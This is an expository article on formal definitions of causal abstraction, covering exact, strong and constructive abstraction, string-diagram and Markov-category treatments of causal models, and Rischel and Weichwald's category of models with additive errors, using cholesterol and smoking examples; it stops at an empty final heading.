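# Category-Theoretic and Measure-Theoretic Formalizations of Causal Abstraction

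## Causal models, interventions and the τ-based definitions of abstraction

A causal model describes how the parts of a system affect one another, and so what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. Most systems can be modeled this way at several levels of detail. A physicist can model a gas by its individual molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a neuroscientist can model single neurons or the average activity of a brain region. A causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed low-level model and a coarser high-level model under which the two make consistent predictions about the effects of interventions. When this relation holds, the high-level model alone is enough to correctly answer any question about its variables.

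In climate science or medicine, researchers usually cannot access the detailed system and want to know when they can still trust a coarse model. Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that with trained neural networks, by contrast, researchers know the low-level model perfectly, because it is the network itself, and look for a model that abstracts it and that humans can interpret.

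The first formal definitions of causal abstraction use a function, τ (tau), that turns each detailed state into a coarse one. Later authors restated the abstraction relation in category theory, the mathematics of maps and their composition, and in measure theory, the general theory behind probability. Understanding either line of work requires some familiarity with causal models and the τ-based definitions.

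### Causal models and interventions

Doctors once considered total blood cholesterol an important variable in heart disease risk. Trials that assigned diets to raise or lower it gave conflicting results, with higher cholesterol meaning more heart disease in some trials and less in others. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflict to the two kinds of cholesterol that make up the total. According to the consensus they cite, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) is harmful and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) is protective. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

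A toy example with invented numbers shows the problem. Let L and H be LDL and HDL levels, each low (0) or high (1), and let D be 1 for a person with heart disease. L and H are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of disease, P(D=1), is 0.1 at (L,H) = (0,0), 0.6 at (1,0), 0.2 at (0,1) and 0.7 at (1,1). High LDL adds 0.5 to the risk and high HDL adds 0.1. Real HDL would lower the risk, but the example only requires the two effects to differ.

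A *directed acyclic graph* represents the structure of such a model, with one node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no path of arrows that returns to its starting point. Here the graph is L → D ← H. The direct causes of a variable X are called its *parents*, written Pa(X), so Pa(D) = {L, H}.

A *structural causal model* puts equations on the graph. In the notation of Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, it is a tuple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V holds the variables of interest, U the background factors that the model does not explain, P(U) their distribution, and F one function for each variable in V:

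V_i = f_i(Pa(V_i), U_i).

All the randomness comes from U, so fixing U determines every other value. In the toy model, U_D could be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, with D = 1 exactly when U_D is below the risk at (L,H).

A *causal Bayesian network* replaces the equations with the conditional probabilities P(X | Pa(X)) for each node. The joint distribution is their product, here P(l,h,d) = P(l) P(h) P(d | l,h). A network is enough to determine the effects of interventions on a population, but it contains less information than a structural model and is not enough to determine whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy on another diet.

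The rule that gives a variable its value from its parents is its mechanism, and in a network each mechanism is a *Markov kernel*. A Markov kernel k from a set X to a set Y assigns to each input x a probability distribution over outputs, so that k(y | x) ≥ 0 and Σ_y k(y | x) = 1. For finite sets it is a matrix whose rows sum to 1. The mechanism of D has four rows, one for each setting of L and H, and the row for (1,0) reads (0.4, 0.6). An ordinary function is a kernel whose rows each contain a single 1. Kernels compose as matrices multiply: to run f and then g, one sums over the intermediate values,

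(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x).

A *do-intervention*, do(X=x), sets X to the value x and cuts it off from its usual causes. In a structural model, it replaces the equation for X with X = x. In a network, it deletes the factor P(X | Pa(X)) and leaves the others unchanged, so that P(h,d | do(L=1)) = P(h) P(d | 1,h). Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. In the toy model, 81% of people with heart disease have high LDL, because disease is evidence of high LDL. If an experimenter imposed the disease by do(D=1), the share with high LDL would stay at 50%, because the intervention removes the arrows into D.

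### The consistency square and exact transformations

Total cholesterol is T = L + H, with values 0, 1 and 2, so the abstraction map is τ(l,h,d) = (l+h, d). The candidate high-level model has the graph T → D. T takes its three values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and P(D=1 | T) is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for T = 0, 1 and 2. The disease rate at T = 1 is 0.4 when nobody intervenes because half of the people in that group have high LDL and a risk of 0.6, and the other half have high HDL and a risk of 0.2.

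To test whether this model abstracts the detailed one, start from a low-level intervention i. One can carry it out in the low-level model and push the resulting distribution through τ, adding up the probabilities of all detailed states that share a coarse state. Or one can first translate i into a high-level intervention, ω(i), and carry that out in the high-level model. The *consistency square* is the requirement that both routes arrive at the same distribution:

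τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)).

Rubenstein and colleagues based the first general definition on this equation. Each model has a set of allowed interventions, I_L for the low-level model and I_H for the high-level one. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level one if some surjective, order-preserving map ω from I_L to I_H satisfies the equation for every i in I_L. Surjectivity means that each allowed high-level intervention has at least one low-level implementation. In the ordering, one intervention precedes another if the second makes all the same settings and perhaps some more, as do(L=1) precedes do(L=1, H=0).

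Without the order condition, an undisturbed system can count as a manipulated one. Suppose X₁ is random, X₂ always equals −X₁, and the high-level variable is their sum. The sum is always 0 without any intervention, so a map ω that translates "no intervention" into "set the sum to 0" satisfies the equation. Rubenstein and colleagues give this example to show why agreement between distributions is not enough.

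They also prove that some aggregates give an exact transformation. In their linear model, variables W₁,…,W_n affect variables Z₁,…,Z_m through a matrix of coefficients, and the only interventions allowed are those that set all the W's, all the Z's or both. If every column of the matrix has the same sum, the average of the W's and the average of the Z's form a causal model that is an exact transformation of the original. Equal column sums mean that each W has the same total effect on the Z's, so a given rise in the average of the W's has the same effect on the average of the Z's whichever W's are raised. The two kinds of cholesterol fail this condition because their effects on the risk are 0.5 and 0.1.

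### Strong and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, narrowed the definition because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of ω, can make a model an exact transformation of one that it does not resemble at all. They made two changes. Agreement has to hold for each context, meaning each full setting u of the background variables, and not merely on average. Formally, there must be a surjective map τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts such that

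τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

where M(u, i) is the state that model M reaches in context u under intervention i.

The other change derives ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. To translate an intervention i, τ is applied to every low-level state compatible with i. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention j, then ω(i) = j. Otherwise ω(i) is undefined. In the cholesterol example, do(L=1, H=0) forces T = 1 and allows any value of D, so it becomes do(T=1). But do(L=1) alone allows T = 1 and T = 2 while ruling out T = 0, and no do-intervention on T has that effect, so ω is undefined for do(L=1).

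In a *strong abstraction*, τ is surjective, every high-level do-intervention is the translation of some low-level one, and the agreement holds for every low-level intervention that has a translation. These conditions are demanding, and one of Beckers and Halpern's examples fails them. It describes an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Fixing the mass at some positive value still leaves every pair of energies possible, given a suitable velocity and height. The derived ω therefore translates "set the mass" as "do nothing", although changing the mass changes both energies. The high-level model is an abstraction only in a weaker sense, and only if the modeller forbids interventions on mass alone.

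A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which τ computes each high-level variable from its own separate cluster of low-level variables. Some low-level variables may be left over, and the high-level model ignores them. Mass in the energy example breaks this rule too, since it enters both energies. An example of a constructive abstraction is a model of a vote among 99 people whom two advertisements may sway, where the high-level model keeps the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 and whether the proposal passed. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to arise most often in practice. They also conjectured that strong abstractions are constructive under minor technical conditions. In response, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

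### Total cholesterol under each definition

The low-level cholesterol model has 27 do-interventions, including the null intervention, since each of its three variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1. The derived ω is defined on the 15 that set both L and H or neither, and it maps them onto all 12 interventions of the high-level model. The clusters {L, H} and {D} also meet the requirements. The only remaining condition is that the probabilities agree.

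| Low-level intervention | Value of T | P(D=1), low-level model | P(D=1), high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| do(L=0, H=0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| do(L=1, H=0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| do(L=0, H=1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| do(L=1, H=1) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| do(L=1) | 1 or 2 | 0.65 | no counterpart |

The square does not commute for the two middle rows. Both interventions translate to do(T=1), but they lead to risks of 0.6 and 0.2, so "set total cholesterol to 1" has no definite effect. Replacing 0.4 with another number would not help, because no single number can equal both risks. The high-level model is therefore neither a constructive nor a strong abstraction of the low-level one, and no other model on T and D could be either with this τ.

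Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement that fails here the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects under τ. Cholesterol is one of their examples. They add that the condition is hard to verify when the true mechanisms are unknown, and that ordinary dimensionality reduction violates it whenever the discarded information affects downstream variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) contains a continuous version of the cholesterol example, in which interventions shift the means of the variables. Under one interpretation of these interventions, neither an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease nor the reverse arrow gives a valid model.

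Exact transformations are more forgiving, because the modeller chooses what to allow. Strike the two mixed settings, do(L=1, H=0) and do(L=0, H=1), from the list. Interventions on one kind of cholesterol alone must go as well, since they leave T random in a way that no high-level do-intervention reproduces. That leaves the null intervention, do(L=0, H=0) and do(L=1, H=1), each either by itself or together with a setting of D. On these nine the square commutes, and the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. (The mixed settings could even stay wherever the intervention also fixes D, as there is then nothing left to predict.)

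The drawback is that the high-level model also loses do(T=1), because ω has to be surjective. The 0.4 figure remains in the model, but it only describes untreated people and depends on the makeup of the population. If 80% of the population had high LDL instead of 50%, the disease rate among people with T = 1 would be 0.52. So the transformation is exact, but a doctor can't use it to predict what happens when a patient's total goes to 1.

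Suppose instead that high LDL and high HDL each added 0.3 to the risk. Both mixed settings would then give a risk of 0.4, and the high-level model would pass every test, with all 15 translatable interventions allowed. However, Beckers and Halpern also require agreement in every context. This requirement is met if a single background number U_D determines who falls ill, because equal risks then mean that the same people fall ill under either mixed setting. It is not met if separate background factors govern a person's response to LDL and to HDL, because different people then fall ill under the two settings even though the risks are equal. Lorenz and Tull state a probabilistic version of constructive abstraction that compares only the kernels, so it is enough for that version that both risks are 0.4.

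### What remains awkward

The diet trials suggest that do(T=1) could instead be read as a probability distribution over ways of carrying it out. If half the patients reach T = 1 through LDL and half through HDL, the risk is 0.4, as in the high-level model; if nine in ten do so through LDL, it is 0.56. Specifying the distribution removes the ambiguity. Xia and Bareinboim read high-level interventions in roughly this way, as distributions over low-level ones. But τ and ω are both functions from the low level to the high level, and neither can represent these probabilities. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, similarly object that a list of allowed interventions can exclude an implementation but cannot record that it is rare. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the definitions, also considers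 random maps from the low level to the high level, for modellers who are unsure how the two correspond.

Few real abstractions are exact, and people tend to simplify in stages, so errors can accumulate. For example, the T → D model can be simplified further by merging T = 1 and T = 2 into one value, "raised", with the observed disease rate of 0.5. The first simplification misstates the risk by at most 0.2, and so does the second. Together they misstate it by at most 0.3, with the largest error for a patient with high HDL alone. When error is measured by absolute differences, the total never exceeds the sum of the errors at each step. Some other common measures of the distance between distributions do not guarantee this. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations compose, but their definition does not cover inexact ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the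 τ-based approach to approximate agreement, with an error that depends on a choice of metric on the outcomes.

An exact transformation also requires the modeller to supply two maps, one for states and one for interventions, and to check that they fit together. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) contrasts this with a measure-theoretic definition that uses a single map for both. Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map ω from the state map τ, which prevents a bad choice of ω but leaves 12 of the 27 interventions in the cholesterol model without a translation. One of these is do(L=0), which is roughly what a drug that lowers LDL does.

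## Writing a causal model as a functor and an intervention as a change of diagram

Each categorical account of abstraction first represents a single causal model as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with a rule that assigns a stochastic matrix to each box. An intervention is an edit to the diagram.

### Stochastic matrices as a category

Suppose a drug lowers LDL in 80% of the people who have high LDL and has no other effect. As a Markov kernel from the LDL level before treatment to the level after it, the drug is a matrix F with rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). Another kernel, G, leads from the LDL level to heart disease. In the cholesterol model the risk is 0.15 under do(L=0) and 0.65 under do(L=1), so G has rows (0.85, 0.15) and (0.35, 0.65). Treatment followed by its effect on disease is the matrix product, written here with semicolons between rows:

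(1, 0; 0.8, 0.2) × (0.85, 0.15; 0.35, 0.65) = (0.85, 0.15; 0.75, 0.25).

The last entry is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.25, so the drug cuts the risk for someone with high LDL from 65% to 25%.

A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, also called morphisms. Two arrows compose whenever one ends where the other begins. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. In the category FinStoch, the objects are finite sets, the arrows are stochastic matrices, and composition is the matrix product.

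Kernels f and g also have a product f ⊗ g, which applies them independently, so its entries are f(w | x) g(z | y). The product X ⊗ Y of two finite sets is the set of pairs (x, y). A category with this kind of product, whose factors can be swapped, is *symmetric monoidal*. In FinStoch, an arrow from the one-element set I to X is a matrix with a single row, which is a probability distribution on X.

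A *string diagram* is a drawing of such arrows, usually read from bottom to top. Boxes stand for arrows and wires for objects. Stacking two boxes and joining their wires represents composition, and placing them side by side represents ⊗. Waseem (2024), in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, traces the notation to the physicist Roger Penrose, who used it to track tensor indices. Some algebraic laws become trivial in this notation. For example, (h ⊗ i) ∘ (f ⊗ g) and (h ∘ f) ⊗ (i ∘ g) have the same diagram.

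### Copying and discarding

One cause can have several effects, so a diagram must be able to send a value to several places. FinStoch has an arrow that copies x to (x, x), drawn as a dot where a wire splits, and an arrow that discards x, drawn as a wire that ends. In *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, Fritz (2019) built on work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs, and gave the name *Markov category* to a symmetric monoidal category in which every object has copying and discarding arrows that obey a few laws. Copying a value and discarding one copy leaves the value unchanged. The copies are interchangeable, and copying either one again gives the same result. Copying or discarding a pair means copying or discarding each part. Discarding the output of any arrow is the same as discarding its input. In FinStoch, this last law requires each row of a matrix to sum to 1.

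Copying obeys no such law in general, because running f once and copying the result can differ from copying the input and running f on each copy. An arrow is *deterministic* if the two agree. For a patient with (L,H) = (1,0), running the disease mechanism once and copying the result gives "ill, ill" with probability 0.6, while running it separately on two copies of the input gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The results can agree only if every probability equals its own square, and so is 0 or 1. The deterministic arrows of FinStoch are therefore exactly the ordinary functions, which include the abstraction map τ.

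Fritz uses axioms rather than matrices because the same axioms hold for many kinds of probability. They hold for finite sets, for Gaussian kernels, which send x to Ax plus Gaussian noise, and for kernels between arbitrary measurable spaces, the general setting for continuous variables. A theorem that uses only the axioms therefore needs one proof instead of several. Fritz compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code. A definition of causal abstraction stated using only these axioms also applies without change to real cholesterol levels, which are continuous.

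Some theorems need assumptions beyond the basic axioms, commonly that the category has *conditionals*. This means that the outputs of a kernel with several outputs can always be generated one after another, where each can depend on the earlier ones. The assumption holds for finite sets, Gaussian kernels and standard Borel spaces, which include the real line, but not for measurable spaces in general.

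### The graph as syntax and the functor as its meaning

*Causal Theories* (Fong, 2013), a master's thesis at Oxford, separates the graph of a causal model from its probabilities. The graph generates a *free category*, whose arrows are all the diagrams that can be wired together from basic pieces. These are copying and discarding arrows for each variable and one box for each mechanism, with the variable's parents as inputs and the variable as output. Two diagrams are equal only if the laws for copying and discarding turn one into the other. At this stage the boxes are only names, with no probabilities assigned to them.

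For L, H → D the boxes are l and h, which have no inputs, and d, which has inputs L and H and output D. In the diagram of the whole network, l and h sit at the bottom, and the wire above each of them splits in two. One branch of each wire runs into d. The other branches run straight to the top, where they and the wire from d are the three outputs. As a formula, the diagram is

(id_L ⊗ d ⊗ id_H) ∘ (copy_L ⊗ copy_H) ∘ (l ⊗ h),

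where id is an identity arrow, drawn as a plain wire. If nobody measures HDL, one leaves out the branch that takes H to the top. A diagram thus records which variables are outputs as well as which cause which. Lorenz and Tull (2023), in *Causal models in string diagrams*, show that directed acyclic graphs with a chosen set of outputs correspond one-to-one to diagrams of this kind.

A *functor* maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another and preserves identities and composition, so F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). The functors for causal models also preserve ⊗, copying and discarding, so a set of values for each variable and a matrix for each box are enough to specify one. The cholesterol functor sends every variable to {0, 1}, the boxes l and h to the distribution (0.5, 0.5), and d to the matrix with four rows. These choices determine the value of the whole diagram, which is the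 joint distribution. For example, the combination L=1, H=0, D=1 has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.

One of Fong's examples has a graph of the same shape, in which whether a person likes a food and whether the food is nutritious both influence whether the person eats it. The free category is the same apart from the names of the variables, but the functor is different.

Fong's models can take values in any symmetric monoidal category, and the probabilistic ones are slightly more general than Bayesian networks. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, require the functor to preserve copying and discarding. They prove that such functors from the free category of a graph to FinStoch correspond one-to-one to the causal Bayesian networks on that graph. They also add a uniform distribution for each variable to the free category, for use in interventions.

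A functor of this kind contains the mechanisms as well as the joint distribution they produce. This matters when some combinations of values never occur. If everyone had low HDL, the joint distribution would leave the risks at (0,1) and (1,1) undetermined, yet the effect of do(H=1) depends on them. For this reason, Lorenz and Tull define a causal model by its mechanisms.

### Interventions as surgery

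The intervention do(L=1) removes the box l and feeds the value 1 into the wire above it. A fixed value is deterministic, so it passes through the dot as two separate copies, one for the output and one for d. The output L is then disconnected from everything else, and the rest of the diagram has the value P(h) P(d | 1,h), as the definition of a do-intervention requires.

To apply do(D=1), we remove d and discard the two wires that led into it. Copying a value and discarding one copy does nothing, so the dots disappear too, and l and h stay unchanged. Imposing the disease therefore leaves the share of people with high LDL at 50%.

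Jacobs and colleagues express surgery as a functor, cut_X, from the free category to itself. It replaces the box for X with one that discards all its inputs and outputs a uniformly random value, and it leaves the other boxes unchanged. If M is the original model, M ∘ cut_X is the model after the intervention. This intervention is closer to a randomized trial than to a do-intervention. Conditioning the result on X=x gives do(X=x), as Lorenz and Tull show in a few diagram steps. In the cholesterol model, cut_L changes nothing because L is already a fair coin with no causes, so observing high LDL and imposing it lead to the same risk of 0.65.

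Lorenz and Tull count any replacement of mechanisms as an intervention, as long as it creates no cycle. In one of their examples, a policy gives people under 21 a 90% chance of not smoking, while older people behave as before. The new box for smoking has age as an additional input, so the intervention adds an arrow to the graph instead of deleting one.

### Smoking, tar and cancer

Surgery on a complete model requires the matrix in every box, but researchers often have data on only some of the variables. Jacobs and colleagues use an example from a textbook by Judea Pearl to show how to perform surgery with partial data. In their invented data, cancer occurs in 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers. A tobacco company objects that some hidden factor, such as genes or stress, may cause both smoking and cancer. Data on smoking and cancer alone are not enough to settle the dispute.

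A scientist then measures tar in the lungs and proposes a diagram in which smoking affects tar, tar affects cancer, and the hidden factor affects smoking and cancer. The data give these figures:

| | Share of people | Have tar | Cancer rate without tar | Cancer rate with tar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 63% | 5% | 17% | 67% |
| Smokers | 37% | 59% | 33% | 91% |

We can compute the effect of smoking because two wires are missing from the diagram. No wire runs from the hidden factor to the box for tar, so the difference between 5% and 59% is entirely due to smoking. No wire runs directly from smoking to the box for cancer, so smoking can cause cancer only through tar.

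What remains is the effect of tar on cancer. Among people with the same smoking status, tar is unrelated to the hidden factor. One can therefore average the cancer rates over smokers and non-smokers in proportion to their shares of the population. That gives 0.63 × 0.17 + 0.37 × 0.33 = 0.23 without tar and 0.76 with it. If everyone smoked, 59% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.59 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.23 = 0.54. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.25 (from unrounded figures). Smoking about doubles the risk, whereas the raw comparison suggested a factor of 3.5. In symbols, with t for the tar level,

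P(cancer | do(s)) = Σ_t P(t | s) Σ_s′ P(s′) P(cancer | s′, t).

In the diagram, the calculation amounts to taking out the box for tar. This leaves a diagram with a hole, which Jacobs and colleagues call a *comb*. It outputs smoking, takes tar as input, and then outputs cancer. They prove that any distribution on three variables splits uniquely into a comb and a kernel that fits the hole, if every combination of values has positive probability. One then puts the two back together with a cut between them, so that the box for tar receives a fresh random value instead of the person's actual smoking status.

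This factorization exists whatever the true causes are, so we cannot confirm from the data that the result is the effect of smoking. That depends on whether the diagram is right to omit the two missing wires. If smoking also caused cancer in some way that left no tar, the same table would give a wrong answer.

### Open models

If we remove l and leave the wire above it open, L becomes an input of the diagram. Lorenz and Tull call a model with inputs an *open causal model*. Such a model evaluates to a kernel instead of a distribution. If we open the cholesterol model at L and keep D as the only output, we get the matrix G from the drug calculation. G is a single arrow that contains the results of both do(L=0) and do(L=1).

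Opening the model at both L and H gives the mechanism d, a kernel from pairs of levels to disease. Its input can be a distribution over pairs as well as a fixed pair. An open model can therefore represent any mixture of the ways to reach a total cholesterol of 1, which τ and ω cannot, but it does not determine which mixture is right.

Open models also compose. The drug is an open model whose input and output are both LDL levels. Connecting its output to the input of the cholesterol model gives the product of F and G. Lorenz and Tull show that open models form a symmetric monoidal category.

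### What the diagrams prove about a single model

*d-separation* determines from a graph alone which variables must be independent, possibly after conditioning on others. The usual version inspects every path between two variables and has a special rule for nodes where two arrows meet. Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, instead test whether parts of a diagram are connected. In their version, Z separates X from Y if X and Y are disconnected after one discards all outputs other than X, Y and Z and removes the wires of Z. The two versions agree on directed acyclic graphs.

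In the cholesterol diagram, discarding D removes the box d, by the law that discarding a box's output is the same as discarding its inputs. The boxes l and h are then disconnected, so L and H are independent. Conditioning on D removes only the wire above d and keeps the box, so L and H stay connected through it and may be dependent. They are dependent in this example, since among people with heart disease, 86% of those with low HDL have high LDL, compared with 78% of those with high HDL.

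Fritz and Klingler prove that, in any Markov category with conditionals, a kernel factors according to a diagram exactly when it has all the independences given by d-separation. The same proof covers finite, Gaussian and standard Borel variables, as well as models that record which outcomes are possible but not their probabilities. It does not cover hidden variables in general, such as a common cause of smoking and cancer.

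*Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) works in the same way to develop a generic version of the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observations. Jacobs and colleagues extend the smoking calculation to any graph in which no hidden common cause links the intervened variable to the part of the diagram that uses it. By their own comparison, their condition is only slightly more general than one that Tian and Pearl had already found. Researchers already knew most of these facts about finite networks, so the main gains are uniform proofs, models with inputs, and calculations that are easier to follow.

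### Two models of the same graph

Functors can also be compared with each other. Let M and N be two functors with the same source and the same target. A *natural transformation* from M to N is a family of arrows α_X: M(X) → N(X), one for each object X, such that every arrow f: X → Y satisfies

N(f) ∘ α_X = α_Y ∘ M(f).

Applying f in M and then translating gives the same result as translating and then applying f in N. This equation has the same form as the consistency square. Jacobs and colleagues use natural transformations as the arrows between Bayesian networks on a fixed graph.

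Suppose M measures LDL at four equally likely levels, and N merges these in pairs into "low" and "high". Then α_L merges the levels, while α_H and α_D change nothing. The equation holds for the disease mechanism only if the two levels in each pair carry the same risk at every level of HDL. It fails for total cholesterol because total cholesterol merges states with different risks. If the equation holds for every box, it holds for every diagram built from the boxes, including the open ones, so the two models also agree about interventions.

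Jacobs and colleagues added uniform distributions for their cuts, which makes the requirement even stricter. Because these distributions are arrows of the free category, α must send uniform distributions to uniform distributions. It therefore cannot merge three levels into two, since that would turn (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) into (1/3, 2/3), which is not uniform.

In all these comparisons, each variable has its own counterpart. Replacing L and H with total cholesterol T merges two variables into one, so the graph L, H → D becomes T → D. The two graphs generate different free categories, so the two models are functors with different sources, and natural transformations are defined only between functors with the same source. Describing abstraction as a natural transformation therefore first requires a way to translate the diagrams of one graph into those of the other.

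## Rischel and Weichwald: a category of models whose errors add up

In FinStoch, a causal model consists of an object for each variable and an arrow for each mechanism. Rischel and Weichwald build a second category, FinMod, in which each object is a whole model and each arrow is a way to simplify one model into another. This lets them compare models with different graphs without first translating the diagrams of one graph into those of the other. Each arrow has an error, and when one simplification follows another, the total error is at most the sum of the two errors. FinMod originates in Rischel's 2020 master's thesis, *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, which Weichwald supervised.

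### Arrows between models

An object of FinMod is a causal Bayesian network with finitely many variables, each of which has finitely many values. An arrow f from a model M to a model M′ consists of three parts:

- a surjective map from the variables of M to those of M′, so that each high-level variable v has a cluster of low-level variables;
- for each v, a measurement function fᵐ, which computes the value of v from the values in its cluster;
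- for each v, an *intervention kernel* fⁱ, which takes a value of v to a probability distribution over settings of its cluster.

The measurement functions together form the abstraction map τ. The intervention kernel goes the other way, from high level to low level, and specifies how often an experimenter uses each low-level setting to carry out a given high-level intervention. In the cholesterol example, the map on variables sends L and H to T, and D to itself. The measurement function for T adds L and H. The kernel sends T = 0 to (0,0) and T = 2 to (1,1). For T = 1, the modeller has to choose a weight w for (1,0) and 1 − w for (0,1).

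This kernel replaces the list of allowed interventions in an exact transformation, and it can make an implementation rare without excluding it. For example, one could in principle heat a gas by giving a single molecule an extremely high velocity. A kernel can give that method negligible weight and spread the rest over the states that a heater produces. Because the kernel starts from the high-level value, every high-level intervention has an implementation, so do(T=1) no longer has to be excluded.

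Two restrictions remain. The kernel always sets the whole cluster, so do(L=0), the intervention that resembles an LDL drug, still has no high-level counterpart. Each high-level variable also has its own kernel, so how an experimenter sets one variable cannot depend on what else the experimenter sets.

As Zennaro notes, the thesis lets a modeller leave out low-level variables. The published definition puts every variable in some cluster. *Category-Theoretical Evaluation of Abstraction between Causal Models* (2021), a tutorial notebook by Zennaro, works through an example from the thesis. Smoking causes tar deposits with probability 0.8, and tar raises the risk of cancer from 0.1 to 0.4. The simpler model omits tar and gives smokers a risk of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. A modeller can get the same result under the published definition by putting smoking and tar in one cluster. The measurement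 function ignores tar, and the kernel for "smoker" sets tar to 1 with probability 0.8, just as smoking does in the low-level model.

Arrows compose part by part. Given f: M → M′ and g: M′ → M″, the composite measures by applying fᵐ and then gᵐ. To carry out an intervention in M″, it draws a setting of M′ from gⁱ and then a setting of M from fⁱ. Nothing so far requires the models connected by an arrow to agree, so FinMod has arrows between models that contradict each other, and only the error distinguishes a good simplification from a bad one.

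### Measuring the error

The error depends on a distance between probability distributions. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and draws a sample from p if it lands heads and from q if it lands tails. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* of p and q is the amount of information, in bits, that the sample carries about the coin:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x) is the entropy. It is 0 if p and q are equal, because the sample then reveals nothing, and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Its square root is the *Jensen-Shannon distance*. The distance d(k, k′) between two kernels with the same inputs and outputs is the largest Jensen-Shannon distance between k(x) and k′(x) for any input x.

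Now take a set S of high-level variables. Let P′_S be the kernel that takes each setting of S to the distribution of all high-level variables after that intervention, and let P_S be the kernel that does the same in the low-level model when the experimenter sets the clusters of S. The high-level prediction is P′_S. The alternative route goes down through the intervention kernel, across through the low-level model and back up through the measurement functions. The error of f is the largest distance between the two routes:

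error(f) = max_S d(P′_S, fᵐ ∘ P_S ∘ fⁱ).

If the error is 0, this version of the consistency square commutes for every high-level intervention, including the null intervention, where S is empty. The distributions in the formula include the variables in S, so a kernel that should set T to 1 but sometimes sets it to 2 would add to the error.

The formula takes a maximum over interventions, so the error is set by the intervention that the abstraction predicts worst. Work on trained neural networks often averages over interventions instead. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also uses the maximum when it searches for abstractions automatically, and it calls an abstraction consistent if its error is 0.

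### Why the errors add

The proof uses two properties of the distance. One is the triangle inequality, d(k₁, k₃) ≤ d(k₁, k₂) + d(k₂, k₃). The other is that composing two kernels with the same third kernel, before or after, never increases the distance between them. A kernel applied after them processes their samples, which cannot make it easier to guess which of the two a sample came from. A kernel applied before them only mixes their inputs, and two mixtures with the same weights are never further apart than their most distant pair of corresponding components.

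Take f: M → M′ and g: M′ → M″, and fix a set S of variables in M″. Let P″, P′ and P be the interventional kernels of the three models for S and the corresponding clusters. Leaving out the composition signs, the error of the composite for S is

d(P″, gᵐ fᵐ P fⁱ gⁱ).

The triangle inequality lets us stop at the middle model on the way:

d(P″, gᵐ fᵐ P fⁱ gⁱ) ≤ d(P″, gᵐ P′ gⁱ) + d(gᵐ P′ gⁱ, gᵐ fᵐ P fⁱ gⁱ).

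The first term on the right is the error of g for S, so it is at most error(g). In the second term, both kernels begin with gⁱ and end with gᵐ, and they differ only in between. By the second property, we can strip off gⁱ and gᵐ without making the distance smaller, so the term is at most d(P′, fᵐ P fⁱ). That is the error of f for the cluster of S, which is at most error(f). The argument works for every S, and therefore

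error(g ∘ f) ≤ error(f) + error(g).

In particular, composing arrows with error 0 gives an arrow with error 0, which corresponds to the earlier result of Rubenstein and colleagues that exact transformations compose.

The sum is only an upper bound, because errors can cancel. Suppose an experimenter always reaches T = 1 through LDL, where the true risk is 0.6. The T → D model gives 0.4, an error of 0.17. A second step merges T = 1 and T = 2 into "raised", with a risk of 0.5, and always carries out "raised" as T = 1. This step has an error of 0.09. For the composite, the error is between 0.6 and 0.5, so it is also 0.09, well below the sum of 0.26.

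In categorical terms, the distance makes FinStoch a category *enriched* in metric spaces. The arrows from X to Y then form a metric space and not merely a set, and composition satisfies

d(k₁ ∘ h₁, k₂ ∘ h₂) ≤ d(k₁, k₂) + d(h₁, h₂).

The proof uses nothing else about the Jensen-Shannon distance, so any distance with these properties gives the same theorem. The distance doesn't have to be symmetric. Rischel and Weichwald suggest that an asymmetric one may be reasonable, since the goal is to measure how bad it is to predict one distribution when the other is true.

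### Two air conditioners

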